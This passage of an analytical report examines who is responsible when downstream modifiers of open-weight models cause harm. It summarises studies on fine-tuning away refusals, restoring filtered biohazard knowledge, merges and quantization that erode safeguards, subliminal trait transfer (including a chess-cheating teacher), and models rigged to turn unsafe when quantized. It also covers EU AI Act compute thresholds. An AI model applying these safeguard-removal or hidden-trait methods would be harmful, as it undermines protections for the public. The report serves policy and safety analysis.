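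The outcome of fine-tuning is partly predictable from the base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

The harm required the actions of both parties, though possibly neither intended it. A company that trained a model on flawed code in 2024 can hardly be blamed for the result, because no published work had warned that this could affect the model's behavior outside coding. Several such warnings have since been published, so a company that does the same now has less excuse.

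### Adding knowledge the base model lacked

Showing that a modifier added a capability requires some idea of what the base model would have been like without the relevant knowledge. Researchers can find out by training two models in the same way, except that they leave all text on a certain subject out of one model's data, a technique called data filtering. It is usually used to make models safer, but it also gives direct evidence about a counterfactual that anyone applying the but-for test normally has to imagine.

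O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them removed documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter was a list of keywords, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9 percent in a shorter final one. They tested the models with questions about relatively harmless facts that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On a version of the test that prevented models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

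The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as unfiltered models with the best safeguards added after training.

Another experiment separates releasing a capability from adding one especially well. It fine-tuned the models on general text unrelated to biological threats, which cannot supply missing facts about viruses. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material, quickly stopped working, and the unfiltered model's knowledge returned. The filtered models' scores did not change. If facts about viruses appear after such fine-tuning, the base model must already have had them.

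Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard it was to restore the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting 10,000 steps of training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same result as showing that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, and estimate that this would cost less than $100. Either way, the training takes little computation. Its 305 million tokens are less than 0.06 percent of the number used in pre-training, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run several thousand.

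They think getting the data may be the harder part. Their fine-tuning text came from a set of 24,453 documents, whose creators spent more than $200,000 in total preparing it and other datasets and tests. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. If so, a modifier who adds a capability mainly contributes expertise and well-chosen data, which a measure based only on computation would largely miss.

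This depends on the subject, however. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the viral sequences they had left out. Most of the relevant data is public. Even the largest model matched its counterpart trained on unfiltered data after at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP of further training, or about $80 of computing time. By the usual formula, that is about 0.4 percent of the compute used for pre-training.

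The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), several of whose researchers took part in the study, says that developers sometimes cite filtering of pretraining data to justify releasing their weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering one of the most promising safeguards. If the missing knowledge costs $80 to put back, a developer who filtered can still truthfully say that it came from someone else, but this is a weaker defense than it sounds, at least against the charge of having made the harm easy.

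The knowledge may also come from neither developer. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages containing the answers to the test questions, the filtered models did well. A user can supply missing knowledge without changing any weights by giving the model a document or connecting it to a search engine. The facts then come from whoever wrote the document, while the model's ability to read and reason comes from the original developer.

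### How much a well-funded modifier can add

Most of these experiments used small models or little training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines what a capable and determined modifier could do. While OpenAI was preparing to release an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, the researchers used the company's own training methods to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

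Researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning it kept its general abilities. They also trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser. Its scores on several biology tests rose substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, its score rose from zero to above the level of human experts.

The model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so most of this gain was not new capability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending the refusals and to the browser, though they think the model's knowledge and skill also improved somewhat. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training on data made for that purpose.

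The original model had never refused any of the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. After the researchers trained it on 264 hacking challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, which require more steps, every model they tested failed completely unless given hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either area. OpenAI uses "High" for the level at which it thinks a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

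So even with a large budget, these modifiers released much more capability than they added. This might not hold for other models. The failures in cybersecurity came mostly from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, rather than from ignorance of hacking. The same 264 challenges might therefore have a much larger effect on a base model that was better at long tasks, and it would be misleading to credit the whole difference to the person who supplied the challenges.

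### A measure of contribution

These experiments suggest a way to estimate how much of a harmful capability came from the base model. Choose a level of capability that counts as dangerous, and find the smallest amount of fine-tuning that brings the base model up to it. Then do the same for a comparison model that is as similar as possible but has never seen the relevant material. The measure is

ratio = fine-tuning needed from the actual base / fine-tuning needed from the comparison model.

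A ratio near 0 means that the base model already had the capability and the modifier mostly released it. A ratio near 1 means that the modifier added the capability, with no special help from the base model. A ratio above 1 means that the original developer made the capability harder to add than it would have been in a model that merely lacked it.

Suppose B brings A's model to the dangerous level by fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens. If a version of A's model without the relevant knowledge would have needed 125 million, the ratio is 0.8, and most of the specific knowledge came from B. If that version would have needed 10 billion, the ratio is 0.01, and nearly all of the knowledge came from A.

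Several studies report figures from which we can calculate such ratios. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared models trained on filtered data with one that had gone through "unlearning", which is training that tries to erase knowledge a model has already acquired. They then fine-tuned each model until it could predict medical text as well as a normal model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical documents, but during pre-training they repeatedly trained one of their models to be worse at medical text.

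| Actual base model | Comparison model | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned medicine, then unlearning | Individual medical tokens removed | 0.08 | Rathi and Radford |
| Learned medicine, then unlearning | Medical tokens visible, but no training on them | 0.33 | Rathi and Radford |
| Learned medicine, then unlearning | Whole medical documents removed | 0.67 | Rathi and Radford |
| Learned about biological threats, then safeguards | Documents on biological threats removed | Below 0.1 | O'Brien and colleagues |
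| Medical documents removed, medicine also suppressed | Medical documents removed | 20 | Glarou and Jaggi |

The absolute amounts of fine-tuning matter as well as the ratio. In the last row, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens and the comparison model 0.10 million. The original developer had raised the amount needed about twentyfold, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about a hundredth of a percent of the model's pre-training data. If both amounts are trivial, a modifier can easily get the capability from either model, so a high ratio doesn't show that the original developer provided much protection.

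Nor does the ratio measure blame, since a modifier who deliberately releases a dangerous capability with ten examples has a low one.

### Where the measure fails

The most common problem will be that nobody measured the latent capability. On an ordinary test, gpt-oss-120b would have scored zero on the questions about biological threats, and a regulator who compared this with the score after fine-tuning would have concluded that the modifier had added all of the capability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that standard tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do in the worst case. With open weights, investigators can still check for latent capability years later by fine-tuning the original file on unrelated text and testing the result, as long as someone has kept that file.

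Even that may miss the method that needs the least training, because researchers can only report on the methods they tried. The resulting error could differ between the two halves of the ratio, so it could favor either party.

A good comparison model will also rarely exist. Nobody is likely to use another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a second version of A's model just to settle an argument about responsibility. Investigators could look for a similar model that happened to be trained on different data. Wallace and colleagues did something like this with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which matched gpt-oss-120b on general tests but was trained on about twice as much of certain biology data. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. Halving the data had made no clear difference, but this doesn't show what removing all of it would have done.

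Another option is to experiment on small models and extrapolate, but the existing studies have conflicting results. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a proportion of their pre-training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues pre-trained all their models on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford used more tokens for larger models.

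If investigators find a comparison model, their choice of model can determine the result. In experiments by Rathi and Radford, the ratio for the same unlearned model ranges from 0.08 to 0.67, depending on how thoroughly the comparison model's data was filtered. The original developer's lawyer would prefer a loosely filtered comparison, which makes the base model's contribution look small, while the modifier's lawyer would want the strictest filter available.

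All these comparison models also keep the general abilities that come from pre-training, such as understanding language and basic science. These abilities are a large part of why new knowledge can be added with little further training. If the comparison were instead a model with random weights, almost any capability would seem to come from the original developer, A. That may be true in a sense, but it would make A responsible for everything anyone ever taught its model.

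How much fine-tuning a filtered model appears to need to gain a capability also depends on how that capability is tested. The filtered model trained by Glarou and Jaggi matched a normal one at predicting medical text after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, while the filtered models trained by O'Brien and colleagues resisted hundreds of millions of tokens when tested on factual questions. The models and subjects differed, but much of the gap is probably because a model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts. A test of useful knowledge is better for judging danger than a test of prediction, but harder to design.

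The measure works worst for harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small subset of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with crimes, which it can pick up from almost anywhere. To build a comparison model for emergent misalignment, a developer might have to remove every depiction of a villain from the training data, and the resulting model would differ greatly from the original in other respects too.

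Finally, the ratio counts fine-tuning, so it is unclear what it means when a modifier changes a model without training it, as usually happens in merging and quantization.

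## Merging, distillation and quantization: harm that no single party put there

A developer can merge or quantize a model without new training data, and can distil one using data that looks harmless. Dangerous behavior can therefore first appear at a step where the developer did little and meant no harm. In such cases, who is responsible often depends on whether we apply the but-for test, Hart and Honoré's view that a free and informed act relieves earlier parties of responsibility, or foreseeability.

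### How a merge combines traits

Researchers call the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights a task vector. It has one number for each weight and records everything that the fine-tuning changed. Suppose B and F each fine-tune A's model, producing the task vectors b and f, and C averages the two models. Then

merged weights = ½(base + b) + ½(base + f) = base + ½b + ½f.

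The merged model contains half of each change. Suppose b adds dangerous knowledge but leaves A's refusal training intact, while f weakens the refusals and adds no knowledge. B's model then refuses to give dangerous help, and F's model lacks the knowledge to give it. If half of each change is enough to have an effect, C's model has the knowledge and provides it when asked. None of the earlier models gave dangerous help, and C only did the averaging.

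A merged model can keep one source model's trait and lose the other's. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a small Google model, one to grade medical requests on a four-point scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse harmful requests. The first graded 77 percent of requests correctly, and the second refused 88 percent of requests written to get around safeguards. The researchers merged the two in equal parts by four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 percent of the harmful requests, but none graded more than 12.9 percent correctly, which is worse than guessing.

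The two task vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they were not simply canceling each other out. But the refusal training had changed the weights in every layer four to five times as much as the other training had, and these larger changes dominated the merged model. Models merged in equal shares can therefore influence the result unequally.

The merging method also matters. The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as much data, so the researchers repeated the experiment with equal amounts. Three methods produced models that refused 59 to 69 percent of the harmful requests, but the fourth produced one that refused only 29 percent, about the same as the original model before fine-tuning. A modifier who picks one standard method over another may unknowingly decide whether a safeguard survives. The experiment used a single pair of models built on one small base, so the exact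 figures may not hold for others.

Merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to a 2024 paper by Hammoud and others, subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", which Choudhary and colleagues cite. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that people can use the arithmetic of merging to add safety or remove it. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that merging a fine-tuned model with its earlier version reduced the loss of safety that fine-tuning had caused.

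Some merges change only a model's tendencies. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged models trained to follow instructions with their versions from before that training. The merged models scored worse on a test of toxic language, but their scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60 and 62 percent for a Qwen model. The paper argues that such merges create no new risk, since anyone can already download the earlier version. This but-for argument is reasonable for that kind of merge, but it does not help C, because neither parent of C's model gave dangerous help, and neither did A's model.

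### Who caused the merged model's behavior

Under the but-for test, B, F and C each caused the harm, since the merged model would have been harmless if any one of them had not acted. A did too if B's additions depended on what A's model had already learned. On Hart and Honoré's view, it is hard to single out anyone as the cause. C acted last and freely but did not know what the combination would do, so C's act doesn't displace the earlier ones. B and F did not know either.

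B and F differ in what they could foresee. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, found 547 merges on Hugging Face that involved these models. It describes people merging them with other models to improve abilities such as reasoning. If F advertised a model without refusals, F could expect someone to combine it with a more knowledgeable one. B had much less reason to expect harm because it left the refusals in place.

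C could not have predicted the result from either parent's test scores, but was the first person who could test the merged model. That is a good reason to ask C to test it, even though B and F contributed everything dangerous in it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model normally learns what its teacher's answers contain, so D can read the answers before training and remove any that explain how to do something dangerous. But a student can also pick up some of its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which researchers call subliminal learning.

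Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

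The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let d be the change that separates the teacher from the base model, and let J be a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about Jd. A student that starts from the same base and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference moves by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

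d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's change and usually points partly along it. Matching the teacher's numbers pulls the student toward the teacher in general, including toward whatever produces the teacher's preference for cats. The argument doesn't apply to a student with a different base model, because its J is different and its weights don't correspond to the teacher's.

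Experiments mostly agree with this account, though the boundary is not sharp. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found none between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different models, using many training runs on small models. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did, then measured how much the preference had risen in those runs.

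| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

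A shared base is thus not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually slight.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a teacher model can pass on traits more complicated than a fondness for cats, which is harmless and can be produced with a short instruction. They steered a teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model before this training. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student's training data contained neither names nor French, but the student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names.

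Even skills can transfer. The researchers trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. They also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which could not have been in any model's pre-training data. A student learned part of this skill from unrelated text, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Training on the text alone taught it only the format of the answers. An outsider who distils a closed model often sees only the text, which should limit what transfers this way.

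Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is robust. In their experiments, it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and it depended on the size of the adapter and the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named wolves 50.4 percent of the time with the instructions used in training and 12.9 percent with no instructions. But Tang and colleagues found that traits did transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. Subliminal learning probably isn't a reliable way for traits to spread by accident, but it happens often enough that D cannot treat clean data as proof that the student is clean.

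### Who caused the student's behavior

In the original chain, D's student comes from a different base model, so any hidden transfer would probably be weak. Suppose instead that the student is a copy of A's model, and that B's fine-tuning gave the teacher a harmful trait. D then trains the student on data that contains no trace of that trait.

Under the but-for test, B and D are both causes, and so is A, because the transfer depended on B and D both using A's base model. If D's student had started from another company's base model, the trait would probably not have passed. A's base model may be harmless, and few people would blame A for the transfer, so here being a but-for cause is very weak evidence of responsibility.

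On Hart and Honoré's view, D's act does not displace B's as the cause of the harm, because D inspected the data and found nothing wrong. If B planted the trait on purpose, D is like a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel.

As with emergent misalignment, what a developer could have foreseen depends on when they acted. A developer who now distils one model into another with the same base can expect that some trait may pass to the student, but may not know which. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's, so even a developer who knew the teacher's faults could miss the student's. D therefore has more to gain from testing the student than from filtering the data further. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one way to test the student, which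 is to identify hidden traits from the changes in its weights.

### Distillation without permission

The developer of a teacher model may not want anyone to distil it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger distillation campaign.

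In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning naming six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, TechRadar reported. Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique and says that AI companies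 routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is about permission.

Suppose someone does harm with a student model that a company distilled without permission. The teacher was a but-for cause only if, without its answers, the student would have lacked the capability used to do the harm. The number of exchanges with the teacher shows how much the company took, but not how much difference that made to the student. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the published figures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on the practice.

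The US warning also lists several targets, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If a company distilled all four and any one would have been enough to produce the harm, none of them would be a cause under the but-for test, but each could still be a cause under the NESS test.

Hart and Honoré's view gives a much clearer answer. If the accusations are true, the company that distilled the model acted freely, knew what it was doing and broke the terms of service, so under this view it is responsible instead of the teacher's developer.

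It is less clear that the company removed any safeguard. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo quoted by ASIS that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Anthropic's weaker claim, that such models are unlikely to keep the safeguards, is closer to how distillation works. A student learns to refuse only if its training data contains refusals, and a company that asks for useful answers will collect few of them, so the safeguards can be lost without anyone stripping them out. The teacher's refusals also keep some dangerous material out of the answers, so a student without safeguards won't necessarily know everything dangerous that its teacher knows. The company is still responsible for publishing a capable model without adding its own safeguards, but that is an omission and may be only careless.

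Foreseeability is a reason to hold the teacher's developer partly responsible. Anthropic has said publicly that these distillation campaigns are growing, so it can hardly claim to be surprised by the next one. On Feinberg's view, an act this predictable is less likely to break the causal link. But it would be perverse if a company became more responsible for distillation by warning people about it.

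It is better to ask what the developer could have done to prevent distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. A developer can foresee these purchases but do little about them. Even the most closely guarded models are exposed to some degree. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says one case of illicit distillation involved its most advanced class of models.

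These considerations favor placing the main duty on the company that distills. That company most clearly deserves the blame, but a victim may be unable to hold it accountable. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has asked American lawmakers to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese laboratories, and that the US government had been about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June but did not.

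### How quantization changes refusals

Mild quantization usually changes a model's refusals very little. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six small models. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 percentage points in the formats that kept roughly five or more bits per weight.

More aggressive methods sometimes did far more damage. In 10 of the 45 versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by between 11 and 68 points while the general quality of the text remained good. A developer who checked only the model's writing quality after modifying it would have approved all ten.

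Quantization methods that use the same number of bits can have very different effects on a model's refusals. One common 4-bit format changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 percentage points, while two other 4-bit methods changed them by more than 50 in the worst cases. Kadadekar tested no model larger than about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

The choice of model often affects safety more than quantization does. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested how often five models refused harmful medical requests. At normal precision, refusal rates ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 percent, a wider gap than any that quantization caused, although two of the models became substantially less safe at 4 bits. In earlier work described in *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization instead made some models refuse more often.

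The person running the model can cause similar changes without altering the weights. As a language model writes, it keeps intermediate results about the conversation in a temporary store called the KV cache, and software can round these numbers too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found little change at 8 bits, but at 2 bits one Google model's refusal rate fell from 72.8 to 13.4 percent. At 3 bits a Llama model refused more requests overall, yet answered 12 percent of those it had refused before the rounding. A user who changes a memory setting may therefore be the last modifier in the chain.

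The harm can also be deliberate. Kadadekar cites research showing that a developer can prepare a model to look safe until someone else quantizes it.

### The innocent last modifier

Suppose E quantizes D's model by a standard method, checks that it still writes well and publishes it. The model has mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and a user does harm with it. Under the but-for test, E is a cause of the harm, and so is whoever supplied the dangerous knowledge. On Hart and Honoré's view, E's act doesn't displace the earlier developers' acts as causes, because E did not know about the change. But if nobody upstream knew either, their view gives no way to decide who is at fault.

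If B had prepared the model to become unsafe when quantized, the but-for test would still point to both B and E. Hart and Honoré's view would now point to B alone, since E is only B's unwitting instrument. Foreseeability would also point to B, who was counting on someone to quantize the model.

In both cases, E can argue that the change was invisible in the model it received. This is true, but E could have found the change by testing the quantized version for refusals as well as for quality. Such a test would reveal the accident and might well reveal the trap, and E would not need to know which it was. The original developer, A, cannot know that E in particular will quantize the model, but quantization is so common that A can expect someone to do it. A could therefore test its model once in the most popular formats before release and publish the results.

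Other modifiers quantize models that are already openly unsafe. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Only 24 percent of those makers also distributed compressed copies. One converter published 364 of these copies among more than 26,000 models of all kinds, apparently without singling them out. Another published 936 and chose models with words such as "uncensored" in their descriptions. Both did the same technical work, but only the second clearly made the informed choice that Hart and Honoré require.

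The but-for test may excuse both of them, just as it may excuse E when G publishes an equally good unlocked model. People make an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, so if one converter had declined, a user could often have found another copy. Yet 10a Labs considers compression the step that makes these models available to application developers at scale.

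## Thresholds based on the share of training compute

It is hard to work out in advance who would count as the cause of a harm, so regulators have looked for something a modifier can measure before releasing a model. In the European Union, a modifier generally takes on the duties of a provider only if its modification uses more than a third as much training compute as the original model did, and B to E all use far less than that.

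### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act, people can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this makes them the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when it does. The Commission published them in July and adopted them in November as C(2025) 7719, with slightly different paragraph numbers. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

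A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's usual sign of this is that the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of such a model only if the modification significantly changes its generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The "indicative criterion" for a significant change is

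compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

An indicative criterion is evidence of a significant change, not its definition, so the European Commission could in principle treat someone as a provider because of a small but dangerous modification. But it has given modifiers little reason to expect this. Its *General FAQ* tells them that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with using more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines describe exceptions in both directions for the 10^23 criterion. They describe none for the one-third criterion and only include a general reminder that each case needs its own assessment.

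The rule applies only to modifiers who are independent of the original developer. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. It is less clear whether a customer counts as independent when they fine-tune a model through the original developer's own service. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may matter in such cases.

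### The Commission's reasons

The Commission argues that not every modification should create a new provider. It compares this with general EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It expects a modification that meets the compute threshold to change the model enough that regulators and companies building on it need new documentation. A modifier who does that much training has probably also used a lot of data, which raises copyright questions.

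For systemic-risk models, the Commission adds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This is a sensible reason to assign duties to the modifier, but it also applies to some small modifications. The modifications that produced the first cases of emergent misalignment used very little compute, and the original developers could hardly have foreseen their effects.

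None of these reasons explains why the threshold is one third rather than a fifth or a half. The Commission does explain why it chose a share instead of a fixed amount. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a model with more parameters, so a fixed threshold would be easier to cross with a large model than with a small one. With a relative threshold, the number of parameters cancels out. A modifier who trains all of a model's weights crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original training used.

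However, this treats models equally only if they were originally trained on the same amount of data. The guidelines list the compute of several real models without naming them. One has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while another has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion. A modifier would need to train the smaller model on 12 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, but the larger one on only about 3.3 trillion. As developers train their models on more data, the same modification becomes a smaller share of the original compute.

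### The duties that follow

A modifier that crosses the threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for the modification. It must document its changes for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy covering the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

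The duties are much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model, because the Commission then presumes that the modified version is one too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

A modifier can have duties before the original developer does. Developers who released a general-purpose model before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the rules seem to apply to a third party that significantly changes such a model after August 2, 2025, though only for the change.

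The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

### The threshold for A's model

A trained its model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier knows this figure, the threshold is a third of it, or 10^24 FLOP. To cross it, a modifier would have to train all 50 billion parameters on more than 3.3 trillion tokens, whereas B used 100 million. This would cost about $3.3 million at the computing price Maiwald and colleagues reported.

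If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of one of the AI Act's general thresholds instead.

- For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

A's model took less than 10^25 FLOP, so unless the Commission has designated it as a systemic-risk model for some other reason, the fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, thirty times lower than the threshold based on A's actual compute. A modifier could cross the fallback threshold by training on 111 billion tokens, at a cost of about $110,000. By keeping its training compute secret, A could impose duties on a modifier who would otherwise have none. A modifier near the threshold has good reason to ask for the figure, but the one-third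 rule gives A no reason to supply it.

The fallback can also be too high. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. If it designated A's model, the fallback would rise to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the real threshold. A modifier who used 2 × 10^24 FLOP would then have the full duties of a systemic-risk provider if it knew A's training compute, but would fall below the fallback if it did not.

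### What counts as training compute

For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a systemic-risk model, or to find out whether a model is one, it counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

This broader, cumulative measure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data written by a model), unless that data is publicly accessible. Compute used to generate data that the developer discards also counts. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. When a developer merges models, the compute used to train the weights that went into the merge counts too.

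The cumulative measure leaves out several other costs:

- testing a model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- experiments whose only benefit is what people learned from them
- training the teacher used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as one that grades another model's answers

Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer can calculate the total from the model's size and the number of tokens, or from the use of hardware:

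compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

In one example, the Commission assumes that a chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, which comes to about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, B's fine-tuning would take one chip about 17 hours. Reaching A's threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take about 560,000 chip-hours, or a little over three weeks with a thousand chips.

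The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. This tolerance matters more for a ratio than for a single figure, because both estimates can be wrong. If the modifier's and the original developer's estimates can each be off by the maximum in opposite directions, a reported share between about 18 and 62 percent could correspond to a true share above or below one third. In practice the error will often be smaller, because a modifier who fine-tunes all the weights can compare numbers of tokens, which developers usually know precisely.

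### Applying the rule from B to E

B used 3 × 10^19 FLOP. The threshold is about 33,000 times that amount if B knows A's training compute, and about 1,100 times that amount if it doesn't. Using an adapter would put B even further below the threshold.

C's merge is harder to classify. C did only about 10^11 operations, none of them training, so on the most natural reading C is far below the one-third threshold. But the training behind both parents counts toward the merged model's cumulative total. If it also counted as part of C's modification, C could become a provider just by averaging the parents' weights. The provision on merging concerns the finished model's total, which suggests that the parents' training does not count as part of C's modification.

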